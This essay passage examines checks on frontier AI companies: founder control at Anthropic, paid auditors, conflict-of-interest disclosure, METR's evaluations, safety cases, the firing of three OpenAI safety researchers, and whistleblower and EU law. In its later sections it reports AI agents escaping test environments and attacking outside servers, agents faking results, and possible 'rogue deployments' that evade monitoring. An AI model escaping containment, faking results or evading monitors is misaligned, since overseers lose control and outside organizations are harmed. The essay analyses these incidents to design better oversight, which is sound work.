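There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role, since they know the company well and could protect it from trustees who had become careless or fallen under someone's influence. The co-founders cannot vote in the employees' ballot. But the employees hold shares whose value may depend on the outcome, and those who distrusted the leadership are more likely to have left. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated its board without a formal vote. Anthropic's rules would give its staff a legal way to do something similar, though only over one seat.

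The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced the founders to change course. That may be because the founders have given it no reason to, or because the trustees would be reluctant to try. If the company has behaved well, the trust's record can't show whether the trustees would intervene when needed.

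### Protecting the mission from investors

Investors who paid $83 a share want a return, and some would probably vote for directors who promised to release models faster. Founders who can't lose such a vote can delay a release even if shareholders object. They also have reason to want secure control because OpenAI's board lost its 2023 dispute even though it could cite the company's mission in its support. In the filing, Anthropic describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

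The founders may be the right people to keep control, since most of them have worked on the dangers of AI for years and a new owner might care much less. Founder control is also common among technology companies and has not obviously harmed their investors. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies can more easily insist on having several classes of stock, so the share structure may not explain the difference. Returns to investors are also a poor measure of whether founders use power well.

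A structure that stops investors from overruling the founders when they wisely delay a release also protects a reckless decision to go ahead. "Distinctly equipped" is also the kind of judgment that self-serving bias would favor, since the founders benefit from it and no test can settle it.

Sharing control among seven people partly answers the objection that Sutskever and Brockman raised in 2017 to giving one man a path to absolute control. How much it helps depends on how independently the seven think. If each had a 20% chance of misjudging a decision, and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the figure would be 20%. Anthropic's founders left the same company for similar reasons, and two of them are siblings, so the figure is probably well above 3%. When most of the founders can't agree, the special share follows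 the public shareholders' votes, so a divided group loses its control.

Taking votes away from investors leaves open who should have them. Anthropic could have kept investors out just as well by giving the founders' 50.1% to the trust. The founders could answer that trustees know less about the technology, that a body that picks its own members can drift over the decades, and that dividing power between two groups is safer than giving it all to one. These are good reasons not to give the trust all the power, but weaker reasons to let a committee that includes a founder challenge the trust's choice of director.

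Anthropic's founders lose their share of the vote once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. While exactly three remain, two of them could decide how to cast a majority of the shareholder vote. The trigger depends on founders leaving, not on what the company's models can do. If Anthropic built a superintelligence while most of its founders were still there, they would have their full voting power when a mistake about their own fitness would do the most harm. A different trigger could pass the share to the trust, or to some outside body, once the models reached a capability level the company had named in advance.

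## Checks from outside: evaluators, courts, staff disclosures and law

People outside an AI company may find it easier to question its leaders than directors or employees do, because they don't owe those leaders their jobs. But the company often decides which outsiders to let in and what to show them, and sometimes it pays them. Researchers in other fields have measured how much such arrangements matter.

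### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor, often for less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

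All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and a random half came under new rules. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

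Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of the time that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reduction. The improvement in reporting did not come from attracting more honest auditors, because auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones.

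The trial was mainly about lying, because an auditor who writes down a reading just under the limit without taking it knows that the report is false. The new rules might also reduce sincere bias, since an auditor with a flat fee has less reason to hope for a clean result, but the trial did not test this. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

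Under the old system, plants chose and paid their auditors, and almost nobody checked the readings. The audits were unreliable even though auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for inaccurate reports.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

An easier remedy is to keep the payments but disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was high.

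Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know this, and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase, so disclosure left them worse off.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or that disclosure may make them feel morally licensed to exaggerate. The first explanation is easier to believe, because moral licensing has replicated poorly. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reported further studies in which people were better at discounting biased advice when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

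Other laboratories have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. That is a good point about motivated reasoners, who are not lying, but Cain has an interest in defending a finding he helped make famous. Disclosure may not usually backfire, but it is an unreliable remedy by itself.

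People who disclose a conflict of interest may also think their judgment needs little correction. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which doctors thought gifts from drug companies were less influential than patients did. When an AI company's executives mention their shares before giving an opinion on regulation, listeners should get a second opinion rather than trust the first one more because of the disclosure. A company could make that easier by publishing its own estimate of a model's risks next to one from someone with no stake in the release.

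### When having to answer to others improves thinking

Philip Tetlock, who ran the simulated murder trial, and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance, as in that trial, that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know their audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a decision than about its outcome.

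Accountability can fail or do harm when these conditions are missing. People who know their audience's view tend to move toward it. Once people have committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they did. Having to explain a judgment also doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to make a better one.

AI companies often don't meet the timing condition. By the time outside evaluators see a new model, the company has spent months and a great deal of money on it, and its staff have already formed a view on whether to release it. The company could fix this by telling evaluators before training begins which test results would stop a release. The audience's views are also hard to hide, because companies know roughly what each regulator and evaluator worries about. Choosing the evaluator by lottery late in the process would force staff to prepare for several possible critics.

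Judging the process matters because a bad decision can turn out well by luck. If a company rushes out a dangerous model and nothing goes wrong for a year, its leaders may conclude that their judgment was sound. A reviewer who asks what they knew at the time would conclude otherwise.

### Who chooses, pays and admits the evaluators

One of the best-known outside evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Most of its income comes from donations, with some from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small amount from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR is therefore much more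 financially independent than Gujarat's auditors were under the old rules.

The evaluator METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

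The companies had no right to approve that report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own non-public information, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Four companies stayed to the end, but a company could withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether any others left.

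Even an honest evaluator can give the public too favorable an impression under such terms. If a quarter of all assessments are unfavorable and companies withdraw from half of those, only one in seven published assessments will be unfavorable.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls, including which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The coin experiment suggests that readers will not discount enough for such an admission, though METR made discounting easier by naming particular choices that were affected.

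Government institutes are funded differently but often have the same problem with access. Britain funds its AI Security Institute from taxes but set it up without legal power to demand access to a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for independent outside evaluations in many cases but lets the developer appoint the evaluator. In 2026 California enacted two laws on independent safety assessments and AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. How much these laws help will depend heavily on who picks and pays the assessors.

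The limits of voluntary access became clearer after July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams reports that the two want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. METR itself has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by then METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping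 from tests or faking results.

### Arguing the other side of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some purpose. Engineers in other industries use them, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. A developer might claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It might then divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model would not make ordinary attacks more effective, and support each with test results.

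The developer writes the safety case and also wants a particular answer, which is the situation that produces motivated reasoning. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) call developers' blind spots about their own systems inevitable. They propose that internal and outside challengers review each case explicitly to find flaws. The challengers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. The developer then has to answer each doubt or change the system or the argument.

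Their calculations show why small biases matter in a safety case. They took a seven-part fragment of a safety case, in which every part had to hold, and treated the parts as independent. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. It is easy to rate each part at 99.3% when the evidence supports only 97%. If the developer does so, the seven parts together justify only about 81% confidence, and the argument is almost four times as likely to fail as the developer thinks. A full safety case has many more parts, though several separate arguments for the same claim could make it stronger.

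This review resembles the exercise in which students listed the weaknesses in their own side of the motorcycle case, except that an outside challenger now makes the list. This helps because the challenger has no reason to choose weak objections. But challengers have a side too. The law students who played the plaintiff were no more neutral than those who played the defendant, and a reviewer who is paid to find flaws can always find another one. A third party therefore has to decide which doubts are serious, and challengers should get credit for those doubts rather than for the number they raise.

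Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking AI models, instead of human experts, to estimate the probabilities, which would make the figures easier to reproduce. But a developer that used its own model would bring back the conflict of interest. It would be better to use models from several rival companies and publish all their answers.

METR already does something close to this when it reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports. It published two reviews in autumn 2026, covering different sections of the August report. However, once a company has written its report, it can mostly only defend it. Challengers who saw an outline first could influence which tests the company ran.

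### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Employees may see problems that a company would never show an evaluator. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publicly explain what each of them had done. It also sent staff a memo about the firings, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

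The researchers gave their own version in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which describes three quite different situations:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. The letter states that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation and that he made every effort to follow them.
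- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. By the researchers' account, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter describes how she asked IT to remove it, IT failed to, and she later opened a sensitive email by accident. She told the executive within minutes.

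All three deny leaking information to the press about a supposed new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They also mention rumors about a board-level memo, which they say nobody raised with them. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has a reason to deny punishing safety work, but employers also have fair reasons not to discuss former employees' conduct in public. The three researchers have their own reputations to protect, and in their letter they describe their understanding of the rules but don't include the rules. Both accounts could also be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a policy that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people whose work was less awkward for it.

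If OpenAI was still writing the policies, both sides had plenty of room for self-serving judgment. Researchers who believed in the work would tend to read an unclear rule as allowing it, and executives who found it troublesome would tend to read the rule as forbidding it. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety. An outside investigator could compare the cases without publishing anyone's personnel file.

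Whatever OpenAI's motive was, other employees will probably talk to outsiders less if they can't tell which conversations are allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with safety organizations, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Some cooperation continued after the dismissals, at least in public. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

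### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report dangers, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

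SB 53 would help in court with disputes like the one between OpenAI and its former researchers. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

But the law protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators or journalists. The three researchers also describe most of what they did as ordinary work within their jobs, and whistleblower law fits that poorly because it is written for people reporting a danger or a breach.

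The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report inside their organization or to an authority, and in some circumstances those who go public, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. If an employer punishes a whistleblower, the employer has to prove that it did so for another reason. It is much less clear how far the directive protects someone who works in San Francisco.

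Neither law fits an employee who worries that the company's leaders are gathering too much power. A plan to keep the best model for the company's own use might break no rule and pose no specific danger of mass casualties, yet outsiders would have good reason to want to know about it.

### Documents from lawsuits

Lawsuits can produce records that no company would put in a voluntary report. Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, produced a founder's private journal. In the 1990s, discovery in lawsuits against American tobacco companies brought out millions of internal pages, from which the public learned that company scientists had privately accepted links between smoking and cancer that the companies disputed in public.

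Legal discovery is better at exposing dishonesty than sincere bias, but the dates on internal documents can help reveal rationalization. If a company's managers agreed to a deal in March and the safety argument for it first appears in their emails in May, the argument can't be why they agreed, however sincerely they believe it now. The company's own account of the decision probably wouldn't separate the two dates.

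Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regular oversight. A lawsuit requires a plaintiff with a legal claim, a great deal of money and usually a grievance, so the public learns most about companies whose founders have fallen out. Documents often become public years after the decisions they describe. Many cases settle before trial, and courts can keep commercially sensitive papers secret. Executives who expect a lawsuit may stop writing down their doubts. A regulator that could routinely request documents would avoid some of these problems, but probably not the last one.

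### The EU's first use of its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers. An evaluator like METR has no comparable remedy if a company withholds information.

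So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' escapes. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still studying the replies. People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could open that month or in January.

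The AI Act's exemption for research may limit what those investigations can achieve, because the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents at all. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If it loses that argument, its powers will cover models that companies sell but may not cover their most capable models until they are released, and those models matter most for a company's power.

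The Commission has not yet used these powers to fine an AI developer or take a model off the market, so nobody knows how it would act in a serious dispute. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the new audits. AI companies have less reason to expect enforcement until the Commission or another authority has acted against one of them.

### Outsiders with interests and gaps of their own

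AI developers can fairly object that the outsiders are biased too. METR might raise less money if advanced AI looked safe. Its staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the scenario in which a company overpowers a state, so some of its researchers start with strong views. People also move between evaluators and developers. Before joining OpenAI, Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a frontier developer has a reason to soften criticism of it.

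Governments may be the most worrying outside evaluators because they want to use the models, and most of the estimated risk of extreme power concentration involves a head of government. When Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government cut it off from contracts. If officials could also have blocked Anthropic's next model, they would have had another way to pressure the company.

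Outsiders with known leanings can still be useful, though, as long as there is more than one of them. Suppose a friendly reviewer passes 95% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones, while a hostile reviewer passes 60% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. Someone who starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous should then conclude the following:

| Result | Friendly reviewer | Hostile reviewer |
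|---|---|---|
| Passes the model | 66% likely to be safe | 92% likely to be safe |
| Fails the model | 91% likely to be dangerous | 70% likely to be dangerous |

The figures are invented, but whenever reviewers' leanings are known, a verdict that goes against a reviewer's leaning is much stronger evidence than one that agrees with it. A company that wants the public to believe its model is safe should therefore want some of its harshest competent critics to test it.

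The other half of the objection is that outsiders know less. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they trained a model, so METR has to compete with developers on pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. This is a real constraint, but outsiders don't need to know everything. Gujarat's auditors knew less about each plant than its managers did, and could still measure its pollution. In the exercise at OpenAI, two visitors found weaknesses in three weeks that the company's own staff had apparently missed.

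A better system could copy most of the Gujarat design. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose evaluators by lot and pay them a fixed fee. Evaluators would have a legal right to see the model and its records, with penalties for misleading them, and would have to wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they had tested. There are few frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, so a lottery might only rotate the work among two or three teams. But with so few models, it would be affordable to have a second team repeat the key tests on every model, instead of on a random 20% as in Gujarat.

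Repeating tests works best for questions with a measurable answer, such as whether a model can break into a network. A second team can't check in the same way whether a company's leaders deserve to control that model, and people with different politics would disagree about that even if they had the same facts.

Lawmakers could guard against the government's own interests by dividing power over releases among separate bodies. Evaluators would publish their findings, an agency could delay a release for a fixed period based on them, and the company could appeal to a court. Neither the evaluators, the agency nor the court could tell the company what to build or whom to serve. An agency that wanted to punish a company for refusing a military contract would then have to find evaluators willing to sign a false finding, and would have to persuade a judge to accept it.

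Evaluators could also check facts that bear directly on a company's power, such as who can change a model's training or instructions without a second person's approval, whether the company keeps a more capable model for itself, and whether its internal agents would follow an unlawful order from the chief executive. They could answer these questions without judging whether the founders are good people.
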